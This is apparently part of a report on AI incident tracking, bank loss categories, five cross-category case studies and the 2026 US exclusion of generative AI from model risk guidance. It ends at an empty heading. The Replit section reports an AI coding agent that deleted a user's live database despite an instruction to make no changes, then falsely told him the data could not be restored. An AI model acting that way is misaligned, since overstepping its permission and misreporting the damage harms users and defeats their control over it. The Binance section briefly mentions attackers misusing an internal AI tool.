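Companies themselves disclosed only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. The figure may be lower still for US finance. The consultancy Oxford Economics and the technology company HCLTech published a study of the sector in February 2026. The securities filings they analysed contained no explicit references to AI-related incidents, according to HCLTech's *Measuring AI Incidents and Impacts in the US Financial Sector*. The researchers queried the US regulator's database of filings and reviewed existing reports and taxonomies, as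 Alfi and Cone describe in *Mapping the unknown* (2026).

Banks may have had incidents that their filings don't mention. A large US bank that lost the equivalent of €180,000 through its chatbot would have little reason to tell investors, whichever team dealt with it. The two studies are also compatible because Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched.

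Oxford Economics and HCLTech propose five types of incident for finance: breakdowns in operations, mistakes in AI-assisted decisions, abnormal trading, fraud or other misuse, and breaches of privacy or compliance rules. The bank assistant's wrong answers could be a breakdown in operations or a compliance breach, so a scheme designed for the sector would not remove the overlap. The scheme does record causes and impacts separately, along with the business area that uses the AI. The researchers have not yet tested it with people who work in the industry.

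### Missing cases, duplicates and machine labels

Press coverage affects both which incidents appear and what the entries contain. Lawsuits and fines make news, but new tests and corrected documents usually don't. Allmendinger and colleagues add that the databases overrepresent large companies in English-speaking countries.

Finance is especially hard to see because banks keep most errors confidential. An entry listed under finance may also involve no loss or AI failure at any bank. The OECD's *AI Uncovers Long-Standing Banking Vulnerabilities, Prompting Global Warning* (2026), which has "financial and insurance services" as one of its industries, is based on an official in India commenting that AI systems were finding old weaknesses in banking software. The entry is correctly labelled as a hazard, but anyone counting all entries for the industry would include it with real losses.

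Duplicates inflate the counts. The Air Canada case is in the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor, and Popchanovska and colleagues did not remove such repeats, so it can count three times in their totals. The OECD monitor adds articles to an entry for only four days after an event, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate incidents. A court ruling a year after the original error could therefore create a second entry.

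Automatic grouping also introduces errors. In a test on 351 known incidents, RiskNet's method produced 476 groups, or 1.36 for every real incident. If it split the full dataset at the same rate, the 54,386 incidents it counted would represent about 40,000 real ones. The researchers accepted some splitting because a looser rule, which joined two reports whenever a third linked them, put more than 260,000 reports into a single "incident".

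Language models also assign many of the labels. The model that classified all of RiskNet matched the experts' choice of risk level in only 54% of test cases. In MIT's pilot, four of eight models agreed with the human reviewers on EU risk levels less often than chance. After MIT rewrote the instructions, the best model agreed with the two reviewers as well as they agreed with each other, but MIT measured this improvement on the same ten incidents it had used to find the problem.

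A change in how incidents are labelled can look like a change in the incidents themselves. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* at one time put 35% of incidents in the EU's high-risk class, and MIT's current overview puts the share at 26%. Without relabelling, the share could fall that far only if the database grew by about a third and none of the new cases were high-risk. A revised method seems more likely to explain at least part of the fall.

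### Why a harm label is not a loss category

The public labels do not contain enough information to convert them into the seven Basel event types and so estimate how AI losses at banks are distributed. The table gives some plausible conversions for labels from the MIT taxonomy, which the AIID and RiskNet both use.

| Public label | Event types it could become | What a bank would need to know |
|---|---|---|
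| False or misleading information | Clients, products and business practices; execution, delivery and process management | Whether the main failure was a breach of duty to customers or a process that broke down |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | External fraud; internal fraud | Whether anyone inside the bank took part |
| AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | External fraud; business disruption and system failures | Whether the attacker meant to steal or only interrupted a service |
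| Unfair discrimination | Employment practices and workplace safety; clients, products and business practices | Whether the victims were employees or customers |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Almost any type, or an ordinary credit loss | What the system was doing when it failed |

In every row, the bank may also record no loss, for example if it refuses to honour the assistant's promise. The OECD monitor could still list the economic harm to the borrowers. The Air Canada entry also lists reputational harm, which the Basel definition of operational risk excludes. Conversely, a bank may book a large loss because a document reader entered the wrong account number, without any newspaper reporting it.

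In the fraud cases, the AIID's intent field could distinguish a planted document from a faulty update, but it does not record the outsider's motive, which can determine the category under the European rules.

The databases and the banks also count differently. If one vendor update cost ten banks €18,000 each, the AIID's editors might list one incident with nine variants, and the OECD monitor might create one entry or several, depending on when the stories appeared. The banks' official annual figures would include none of the losses.

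McLemore, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, compares operational losses at US bank holding companies with data on each company's AI-skilled staff. Companies that invested more in AI had higher operational losses per dollar of assets, mainly from external fraud, problems with clients, and system failures. The link was stronger where risk management was weaker. This is consistent with AI losses being spread across several event types, but the study compares whole companies, so it cannot identify which losses involved AI or which team dealt with them.

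## Five incidents that crossed several categories

Databases built from news reports rarely show which team dealt with an AI failure. Accident investigators, courts and public inquiries learn more because they can demand documents and question witnesses. Companies also sometimes publish their own accounts. The five incidents in this section have such records: a fatal crash, an unlawful welfare scheme, a misleading chatbot, a deleted database and a theft of $6.3 billion.

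None of the five incidents happened at a traditional bank. The bank categories still fit reasonably well if "customers" includes welfare claimants and airline passengers, though a road death doesn't fit naturally into any category.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

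The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, the situation exceeded what its braking could handle under Uber's specifications. Uber had designed the system not to use emergency braking when this would only make a crash less severe, and relied on the operator to brake in those cases. The operator was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

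The car was travelling at 45 miles an hour, or about 20 metres a second, and was roughly 110 metres away when its sensors detected Herzberg. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked firmly, at 7 metres per second squared, would have stopped in about 60 metres. A person might have noticed her later than the sensors did because it was night, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

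The incident fits several categories. The driving system misjudged what it saw, which resembles a model failure. The operator and her supervision fall under people and process. A supplier was also involved, because the Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could look for the same dangers as Uber's system. Uber switched both off while its system was driving and did not fully replace them. The NTSB found that this removed a layer of safety redundancy.

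The NTSB found that the probable cause of the collision was the operator's failure to watch the road. It also listed three contributing failings at Uber: poor procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of the operators, and no adequate defence against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Robert Sumwalt, who chaired the board, called the collision "the last link in a long chain of actions and decisions", as quoted in Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber's 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019).

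The NTSB's most relevant finding about ownership is that Uber's group lacked staff with a background in safety management. The NTSB did not describe several safety teams that each left the problem to another. A company can fail to appoint people with the right expertise whatever its risk taxonomy. Uber could also fix the cause without anyone's permission, and after the crash it changed its setup so that Volvo's warning and braking functions were again available while its own system was driving.

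Government oversight was also weak. The federal road safety regulator had published three versions of its policy on automated vehicles, but none included a way to evaluate a driving system. The NTSB listed insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department as a contributing factor, along with Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

Uber reportedly settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, according to FreightWaves' *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*. An Arizona prosecutor decided in 2019 not to charge the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

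This case is often cited as an example of a moral crumple zone, but the NTSB's findings only partly support that description. The operator had real control, since she could have braked in time. But her employer had removed another safeguard, made her the last one, and supervised her badly. She was the only person convicted.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to claim back welfare payments. The scheme divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly among the 26 fortnights of the year, and did not use machine learning. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (Iyer, 2026) matches types of AI failure to public incidents and includes Robodebt with the caveat that it was "an arithmetic estimate-treated-as-fact".

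Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights. Her income averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. To simplify the benefit rules, suppose also that her payment should fall by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight. The scheme would calculate that it had overpaid her by A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in all. But she owes nothing, because she earned nothing while she was claiming. The tax data and the division are correct, but the scheme wrongly treats her average income as what she earned in each fortnight.

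People could challenge the figure with old payslips or bank records. If they did not, the scheme used the average.

In July 2023, a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, described the Robodebt scheme as crude, cruel, unfair and illegal. Its report and the court cases show that lawyers had raised the problem before the scheme began and that others repeated the warning for years.

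| When | Who raised the legal problem | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law | Went ahead with the plan |
| 2017 | A member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, in several decisions | Did not appeal, and kept the scheme |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm, in draft advice | Never asked for a final version |
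| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, one of the government's chief legal advisers | Stopped relying on averages alone in November |

A different department, Human Services, ran the payments, but the Commission's evidence suggests that the boundary between the two organisations did not hide the problem. Early in 2015, before the scheme started, Human Services told the social services minister that the plan would need a change in the law. The proposal that later went to Cabinet stated that no change was needed.

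At a bank, the closest categories would be conduct risk and legal risk, which is part of operational risk. Model risk might not apply, because the Federal Reserve defines a model as a complex quantitative method and dividing by 26 is not complex. A model risk group that followed that definition could reasonably have declined to review the calculation, and so missed the main risk, which was the use of a simple average. A reviewer who asked how the department intended to use the average might have found the flaw in an afternoon.

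The Federal Court recorded in a 2021 class action judgment that the government had claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each, and had collected about A$751 million. The government refunded the money, dropped the remaining claims and paid a further A$112 million in the settlement. In 2024 a public service inquiry found that twelve current and former officials had breached their code of conduct.

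Iyer uses Robodebt as the main example of a failure at a "dependency boundary", where one system treats another's uncertain output as exact. This describes the calculation well, and the same thing could happen when ordinary software acts on a language model's guess. But it doesn't explain why the scheme lasted more than four years. Throughout that time there were people in office with the knowledge and authority to stop it, so in this case the duty to fix the cause had owners, and they did not carry it out.

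### Air Canada's chatbot

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt looked for a flight on Air Canada's website. The site's chatbot told him that he could book at the normal price and apply for the airline's bereavement discount within 90 days. Its answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline would not grant the discount after the journey. Moffatt booked, travelled and asked for a partial refund, which the airline refused.

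He took the case to the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal wrote that this argument in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. That phrase is the tribunal's description of what the airline's defence implied, although it has become famous as the defence itself.

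The tribunal rejected the argument in February 2024, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that a customer had no reason to know that one part was more reliable than another. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. This was negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it.

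Moffatt had asked for C$880. The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, for a total of C$812.02. A bank would leave a loss this small out of its official annual loss figures, because it is far below the €20,000 threshold. The ruling does not bind other courts, though it has attracted far more attention than an award this small normally would.

The airline chatbot case resembles that of the bank assistant that misinformed borrowers about repayment charges. It could count as a conduct failure, because the company misled a customer, or as a failure of technology or process. A supplier or a language model may also have been involved, but the airline told the tribunal nothing about the nature of its chatbot. Iyer also had difficulty classifying the case, which fits both "autonomy", because the chatbot stated a policy that did not exist, and "ownership",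 because of the dispute over who was liable. Iyer chose ownership.

Anyone at the airline could have found the error by comparing the chatbot's answer with the linked page, but it is unknown whether the airline had given anyone that task. Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot in February 2023. An Air Canada representative replied that the chatbot's words were misleading and said they had noted the issue so that the airline could update the chatbot. The airline still denied liability for the error in the case, which was decided a year later.

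Air Canada's legal argument isn't evidence of how the company divides its work, because lawyers may argue that a company isn't liable even if an internal team clearly owns the product. The tribunal decided who was liable to Moffatt and had no reason to ask which department should have checked the chatbot.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea rejected the accusation. Binance published its findings on 3 November. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes from them, and Reuters summarised them in a story that The Korea Times published as *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026).

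The attack had four main steps.

1. In June, an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets, which hold its cryptocurrency, clicked on a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a tool for installing software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had learned who worked on the team.
2. In September, the attackers posed as recruiters and interviewed a second engineer. They asked him to download an "assignment" to his work computer, and it installed malware that his security software did not catch.
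3. On 20 October, the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the computers of two wallet engineers, including the one from June.
4. On 29 October, they logged in to the other wallet engineer's computer, used a permission they had stolen from the first, and ran a script that began sending out the money.

The first transfers went out at about 20:05 UTC and the last at 23:56. Binance's systems flagged large transfers, and the company suspended withdrawals, but that alone did not stop the attackers. Staff had to devise new procedures to cancel the permissions the attackers had obtained. Binance and its partners froze about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total.

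Some coverage gives AI a larger part in the theft than the evidence supports. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) attributes it to "vibe coding", or describing a program to an AI and letting it write the code. The June infection did happen while the employee was installing an AI coding tool, but the malicious file was a copy of Homebrew, which programmers install for many other reasons. Binance dealt with that infection, though the attackers kept the information it gave them about the staff.

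Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, makes a narrower argument in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He thinks the only new thing was that the attackers used one of the victim's own AI tools. The tampered installer, the false recruiter, the malicious file, the reused credentials and the excessive permission were all familiar methods, and none of them needed a model. He adds that most cybersecurity experts have been asking since 2023 what hackers can do with AI models, but few have considered how hackers could use companies' own AI tools.

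Segal is persuasive about the other steps, since each has a long history. It is harder to judge how much the AI tool mattered, because neither Muncaster nor Reuters explains what it did or what it could access. If it could run commands on colleagues' computers, an ordinary administration program with the same powers would have been just as dangerous, and the problem was access more than AI. If the attackers instead used persuasive prompts to make the tool do something its designers had tried to prevent, the weakness was specific to AI. Segal's company sells a system that detects suspicious activity in video calls, so he has a commercial interest in fake interviews but no obvious one in this argument.

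Of the five incidents, this one fits best into a single category, cyber risk. An information security team would clearly lead the investigation, and Binance had evidently assigned someone to detect intruders, since it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats that year. A European bank with the same loss would record it as external fraud and add a cyber flag, but neither label would show that an AI tool had helped the thief.

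It is unclear who controlled the AI tool's access. On 28 November, Binance's co-chief executive Yi He said that the company had loosened some staff permissions during its push to adopt AI that year, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year's AI Push*. The article does not connect the looser permissions to the theft or identify who approved them. The people promoting AI may have changed access rules that the security team believed were still in force, but it is equally possible that the security team agreed to every change.

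Segal also argues that detection may fail even with a capable security team, because an engineer who suspects that a job interview infected his computer can't report it without admitting to his employer that he was looking for another job. Segal has no evidence that this happened at Binance. He recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish staff for reporting such infections. He also recommends running a stranger's code only on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards.

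In its *Security Incident Update* of 30 October, Binance quickly promised to cover all losses with its emergency fund and its own money, and it later apologised. It could also fix the cause. It rebuilt the AI tool, the tool's access controls and the affected wallet system, and it invited three outside firms to carry out audits. The bank with the rented assistant could not have rebuilt its vendor's model.

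### Replit's coding agent

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was using Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs code, to build an application. He had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission. It anyway deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data.

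This failure could have ended up with no owner because it fit several categories. The agent ignored an instruction, which is a model problem, and Replit builds its agent on other companies' language models. The deletion was also a system failure and, for Lemkin, a supplier failure. Replit could have blamed the model's developer or told Lemkin that he should not have given an agent access to important data.

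Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, publicly accepted responsibility within days, writing that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. He contacted Lemkin on the Friday he saw the complaint, and that weekend Replit began automatically separating customers' development databases from their live ones. Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, and said Replit was working on a mode in which the agent could discuss plans without changing anything.

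Replit's repair makes the agent work on a separate copy of the data, so it can't delete the live data, however badly it misunderstands an instruction. Replit could do this without finding out why the model disobeyed or waiting for another company to improve it. Lemkin had banned changes, but only through an instruction that the agent could disregard. He was close to being a powerless owner, because he was responsible for his data but could not enforce his own rule.

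The Replit incident therefore shows that a company can quickly take responsibility for a harm that crosses several categories. It is weaker evidence that the risk was well managed beforehand. Separating test data from live data is a standard precaution, but Replit made it automatic only after an agent had destroyed data. Lemkin also had a large online audience, which gave Replit more reason to respond over a weekend, and an unknown customer might have waited longer.

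Replit is also a young company with one main product, led by someone who could order a change across all its teams. At a large bank, the equivalent decision might involve digital services, model risk and vendor management. That difference in size may explain Replit's speed at least as well as the way it classified its risks does.

### Boundaries or negligence

For each case, a boundary between categories or departments offers one explanation, and ordinary carelessness or misconduct offers another.

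| Case | How a boundary might have contributed | The simpler explanation | Better supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Nobody with safety expertise considered Volvo's braking and Uber's software together | The company tested on public roads without safety managers, and the operator was distracted | The simpler explanation |
| Robodebt | One department ran the payments and another was responsible for the law | Officials continued despite legal advice | The simpler explanation |
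| Air Canada | Different teams may have maintained the chatbot and the web page | The airline did not check the chatbot's answers | Negligence, but its internal cause is unknown |
| Binance | Those adopting AI may have changed access that the security team relied on | An engineer ran a stranger's code on a work computer, and a stolen permission was too broad | Mostly the simpler explanation |
| Replit | The agent, the database and the underlying model are different kinds of risk | Replit had not automatically separated test data from live data | The simpler explanation |

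A category boundary is not clearly the main cause of any of the five incidents. Robodebt is the best evidence against that explanation, because investigators could trace the legal warning from one department to the other. Air Canada and Binance are the two cases where a boundary could plausibly have mattered, but the evidence in both is a guess about how teams divided their work.

The two explanations are also compatible. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, and a gap between teams may cause that failure. Air Canada was negligent because of such a gap if its web team checked the web pages, its chatbot team checked that the chatbot was running, and neither compared the two. It was just as negligent if one team was responsible for both and did not bother to compare them. The tribunal had to decide only whether the airline had been careless, so Moffatt would have received the same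 C$812.02 in either case.

Naming an owner beforehand would probably have helped more in some of these incidents than in others. At Uber, a safety manager with the authority to keep Volvo's braking switched on would probably have changed the result. For the Air Canada chatbot, one employee who regularly compared its answers with the published rules might have been enough. At Replit, someone responsible for what the agent could damage would have had a good reason to separate the databases earlier. The effect at Binance is uncertain, since it had an active security team and the malware got past that team's software. In the Robodebt case, naming another official would have achieved little unless that person had been willing to stop the scheme.

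Iyer draws a stronger conclusion from such incidents, that teams building autonomous AI systems lack named owners for the places where those systems meet other tools and other teams. This is the paper's central premise, and Iyer argues that it is "visible in the public failure record". The incidents do not show this, because an inquiry or a press report may establish that a system failed at a boundary without establishing that nobody owned the boundary, as with Robodebt. Iyer is more careful in the rest of the analysis, which scores hypothetical teams against a set of scenarios and does not claim that real teams behave the same way. Iyer also reports that the main finding disappears if the premise about missing owners is false, so the finding depends on a claim that the incidents do not establish.

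Five cases cannot show how common unowned harms are, even if the account of each is correct. Suppose a researcher drew five AI incidents at random and found that a boundary between risk categories was the main cause of none of them. That result would be consistent with boundaries being the main cause of no AI incidents, or of almost half. If the true share were 45%, a random sample of five would still include no such incidents about one time in 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

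These five incidents became well known because somebody died, a great deal of money disappeared, or a company behaved oddly in public, so they are not a random sample. All five had features of several categories, so we can't tell from them whether such incidents go wrong more often than incidents that fit one category. A harm that three departments each left to the others until the customer gave up would support the argument about boundaries, but it would probably never have reached a tribunal or a newspaper.

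The five incidents also involve different technology: a driving system, a calculation that divided by 26, a chatbot of unknown design, an internal tool that thieves misused, and a coding agent. Only Binance is a financial company. A better test would follow errors inside one large bank, measure how long each took to reach someone who could fix it, and compare those that fit one category with those that fit several.

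## Bank guidance that excludes generative AI

Companies rarely publish how they divide their work, so it was hard to tell in the five incidents how a company's categories affected who acted. Scope exclusions are easier to study because regulators publish them. On 17 April 2026, three US regulators excluded generative AI from their guidance on model risk, which gives a bank's model risk group a written reason to decline to review a chatbot. Whether the chatbot then has no owner depends on the other rules that apply to it and on what examiners ask.

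### What the regulators changed

The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued the guidance together. The Federal Reserve calls it SR 26-2, and the OCC calls it Bulletin 2026-13. It replaced guidance from 2011. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulators also withdrew a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering, and the OCC withdrew a handbook for examiners and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

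The regulators exclude generative and agentic AI models in a footnote because they consider them "novel and rapidly evolving." In the same footnote, they add that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for any tool the guidance does not cover. Traditional statistical models and other kinds of AI remain in scope.

The regulators define neither "generative" nor "agentic", so some cases are unclear. For example, a bank might use a language model to summarise a borrower's accounts, then feed the summary into an ordinary credit-scoring model. The guidance covers the scoring model but not the language model. Validators could still examine the summary, because the Federal Reserve lists input quality among the factors that determine a model's risk.

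The guidance is not binding, and the regulators say they will not criticise a bank for departing from it. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) qualifies this by ruling out criticism for non-compliance "alone". This probably makes little difference, since all three regulators can still act against illegal, unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk.

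The 2011 guidance was not formally binding either, but it referred to "supervisory expectations", which left banks unsure how supervisors would treat a departure from it, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell explains in *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It was also more specific, telling banks to review each model at least once a year and to have contingency plans for losing a vendor's model. The new guidance contains neither instruction.

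The regulators expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC and the Federal Reserve previously had no threshold, and the FDIC's was $1 billion. The guidance may also be relevant to smaller banks that use many complex models. A typical $10 billion bank with a rented chatbot is outside the guidance for two separate reasons, its size and its use of generative AI.

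Bringing generative AI back into scope would therefore not give examiners a rule to enforce. The exclusion probably matters more inside banks, where managers use the guidance to decide which team reviews which tools and how many people each team needs.

### Whether a language model was ever a model

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defined a model as a quantitative method that applies "statistical, economic, financial, or mathematical theories, techniques, and assumptions" to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The 2026 definition requires the method to be complex. It no longer mentions mathematical theories, as the law firm Orrick points out in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). It also excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it.

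These changes make little difference to language models, which are both complex and statistical. Under either definition, language models have more trouble meeting the requirement that a model produce quantitative estimates.

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, picks one, and repeats. Those probabilities are quantitative estimates. The 2011 guidance also said a model has a reporting component, which translates estimates into useful business information, and a chatbot's sentence could arguably be that translation. But a bank has no use for an estimate of how likely "fee" is to come after "without a". It uses the sentence, which is qualitative, and the 2011 definition covered qualitative inputs only if the output was quantitative. A chatbot that answers customers' questions therefore seems to have been outside the old definition too, though a cautious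 bank could have included it.

If a bank instead asks the same language model to read loan applications and estimate each applicant's monthly income, the 2011 definition fits well because the output is a number.

| Tool | A model in 2011? | In scope in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score based on past loans | Yes | Yes |
| Spreadsheet that divides annual income by 26 | Arguably, since the method did not have to be complex | No, simple arithmetic |
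| Neural network that scores payments for fraud | Yes | Yes, if it is neither generative nor agentic |
| Language model that estimates income from documents | Yes, on the ordinary reading | No, generative |
| Chatbot that answers questions about loan terms | Doubtful, because the output is text | No, generative |

The exclusion has the clearest effect on language models that produce numbers. An older neural network and a language model might both estimate an applicant's income, with the same consequences for the loan, but the guidance covers only the older network. If a bank with 200 models rebuilds 50 of them using language models, the number covered falls from 200 to 150, although the bank still relies on all 200 for the same decisions.

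In 2011 the regulators also wrote that qualitative approaches outside the definition should be subject to "a rigorous control process". The 2026 footnote lets each bank decide how rigorous its controls should be, and neither version names a team to run them.

### The case for leaving it out

Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve defended the exclusion ten days after the guidance came out. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (Bowman, 2026), she said supervisors had over time stretched the old guidance "beyond its original purpose". She argued that new and fast-moving technologies may need a different approach, and she expects other risk management and governance practices to support banks' use of generative AI without discouraging innovation.

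There is also a practical argument for the exclusion, because validators typically compare a model's estimates with what later happened, and a drafting assistant makes no estimates. Hsu makes a related point when he recommends evals instead of standard validation. The compliance blog Regulatory Council, which is otherwise wary of the exclusion, accepts in *Bank AI Audits* that validating such an assistant as a model "produces paperwork, not assurance".

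The practical argument is sound for drafting assistants but weaker for a language model that estimates income, because a bank can check the estimates against payslips.

The speed of change is a less convincing reason for the exclusion. It is a good reason not to prescribe particular tests, which might be out of date within a year, but the 2026 guidance prescribes hardly any. It mostly recommends things like a clear purpose, testing before use, monitoring afterwards and well-defined responsibilities. These would suit a chatbot and are unlikely to become obsolete when a vendor releases a new version.

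If Bowman's point about stretching holds for chatbots, the old guidance never properly applied to them, and the regulators took away a mandate that model risk groups should not have had. She gives no examples of the stretching, however, and Sullivan & Cromwell thought the 2011 definition could be read to cover a wide range of quantitative tools.

### The case against

The main objection is that the exclusion weakens the mandate of the people best able to test these systems. Validators know how to design a test, set a threshold for acceptable errors and challenge the staff who built or bought a tool. A bank can still ask them to test its chatbots, but the head of its model risk group can no longer cite the guidance to justify hiring more testers. A head who does not want the work can also use the footnote excluding generative AI as a reason to decline it.

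The regulators recommend that banks keep monitoring vendors' models to check that they are accurate and still fit for purpose. That advice would have suited the bank assistant that misinformed borrowers about repayment charges, but the footnote excludes the assistant from the guidance.

An opinion piece in American Banker objects that the regulators have left bankers to sort out many concerns about AI, particularly agents. That is accurate, but a bank is usually better placed than a regulator to decide which of its teams should do a job. The regulators could have required every bank to make and record that decision without specifying the answer.

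The blog Regulatory Council says to look for "orphans", which are uses of AI that the bank has excluded from model risk management and that have no named owner in operational risk, no vendor file and no record of approval. It argues that a careless "out of scope" label in the bank's list of AI tools can hide this gap, though the exclusion itself does not create it. That seems right, because the label records why one team declined the tool, and a busy reader may take it to mean that no team needs to review it.

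### General duties that still apply

Defenders of the exclusion reply that a bank's other obligations still apply to generative AI. Chris Stanley makes this argument in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (American Banker, 2026), writing that fast progress may make definitive guidance impractical but does not relieve banks of their duty to face the risks.

Regulatory Council gives examples of rules that apply to AI. A tool that summarises customers' private data must meet federal information security standards. An assistant from a vendor falls under guidance on third-party relationships. If AI influences a decision to refuse credit, Regulation B requires the lender to give the applicant the specific main reasons, however complicated the system is.

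Regulation B is the best of these examples because an auditor can test whether a bank complies, by taking a sample of credit refusals and checking whether the stated reasons match the real ones. The regulation would not have helped with the bank assistant, which did not refuse anyone credit. The third-party guidance covers the assistant's vendor, but a vendor manager could follow it without ever reading any of the assistant's answers.

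The regulators also proposed revising the third-party guidance in September 2026, as the Federal Reserve announced in *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026). Bowman had earlier called the existing version vague in its scope and application, but banks that rent a language model must still rely partly on it for now.

### What examiners ask

Examiners began asking about AI without waiting for new guidance. Reuters' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026) reported in June that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, identity checks and sanctions screening. Examiners also asked about vendors, subcontractors, human oversight, plans for failures, and "kill switches" that turn a system off. One of Reuters' anonymous sources said AI now comes up in every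 bank examination.

By October, US regulators were also asking whether banks use Chinese AI, whether they use AI agents in cyber defence, and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

These questions can expose a missing owner, because somebody at the bank has to prepare the answers. They are less likely to do so for a modest customer assistant, which may not appear on a list of higher-risk uses. The bank may also answer an examiner's question about human oversight with only a policy document.

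Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have some tools for making sure AI systems operate safely, though he accepts that recent federal guidance stopped short of setting rules for AI. Regulators still have the power to act against unsafe practices, which supports his argument. But examiners would normally use that power after finding a serious weakness, and an assistant that costs a large bank €180,000 may never seem serious enough for them to act.

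The umbrella group for state bank regulators also published questions, document lists and risk tiers in September 2026 for examiners to use when inspecting AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Most US banks have less than $30 billion in assets, so these tools could reach many banks that the federal guidance does not.

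### The promised request for information and the OCC's framework

When the three regulators announced the exclusion in April, they said that they would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management in general and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They did not list any questions. Regulators use such requests to collect views before they decide whether to write rules. According to Reuters, the request was still only planned in June. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), which the consultancy CRA published in July, also described it as planned.

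On 4 November, the OCC (2026) went further and published a framework for examiners who assess how banks use what it calls "Super Intelligence". Despite the name, the framework is about AI and AI agents in routine business, according to AiSeek's *OCC releases supervisory framework for bank use of Super Intelligence* (2026). It is not binding. It covers uses such as credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service, so it would cover the bank assistant.

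The framework has 16 components, including governance and accountability, extensions to model risk management, compliance, third-party risk, cybersecurity, performance monitoring and testing. It also has a method for sorting uses into risk tiers. AiSeek reports that the OCC created no separate risk category for AI and plans to update the framework as the technology develops.

The OCC's framework weakens both sides of the argument about the exclusion. Critics can no longer say that federal examiners have no written approach to generative AI, at least at the banks the OCC supervises. But the OCC produced the framework less than seven months after it helped exclude the technology for changing too quickly. It dealt with that problem by promising updates, which the regulators could also have done in April.

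The 16 components also resemble the departments of a large bank. An examiner who checks all of them should notice if nobody tests an assistant's answers. But a bank that assigns each component to the matching department could still leave nobody in charge of repairs.

### Calls for tighter rules

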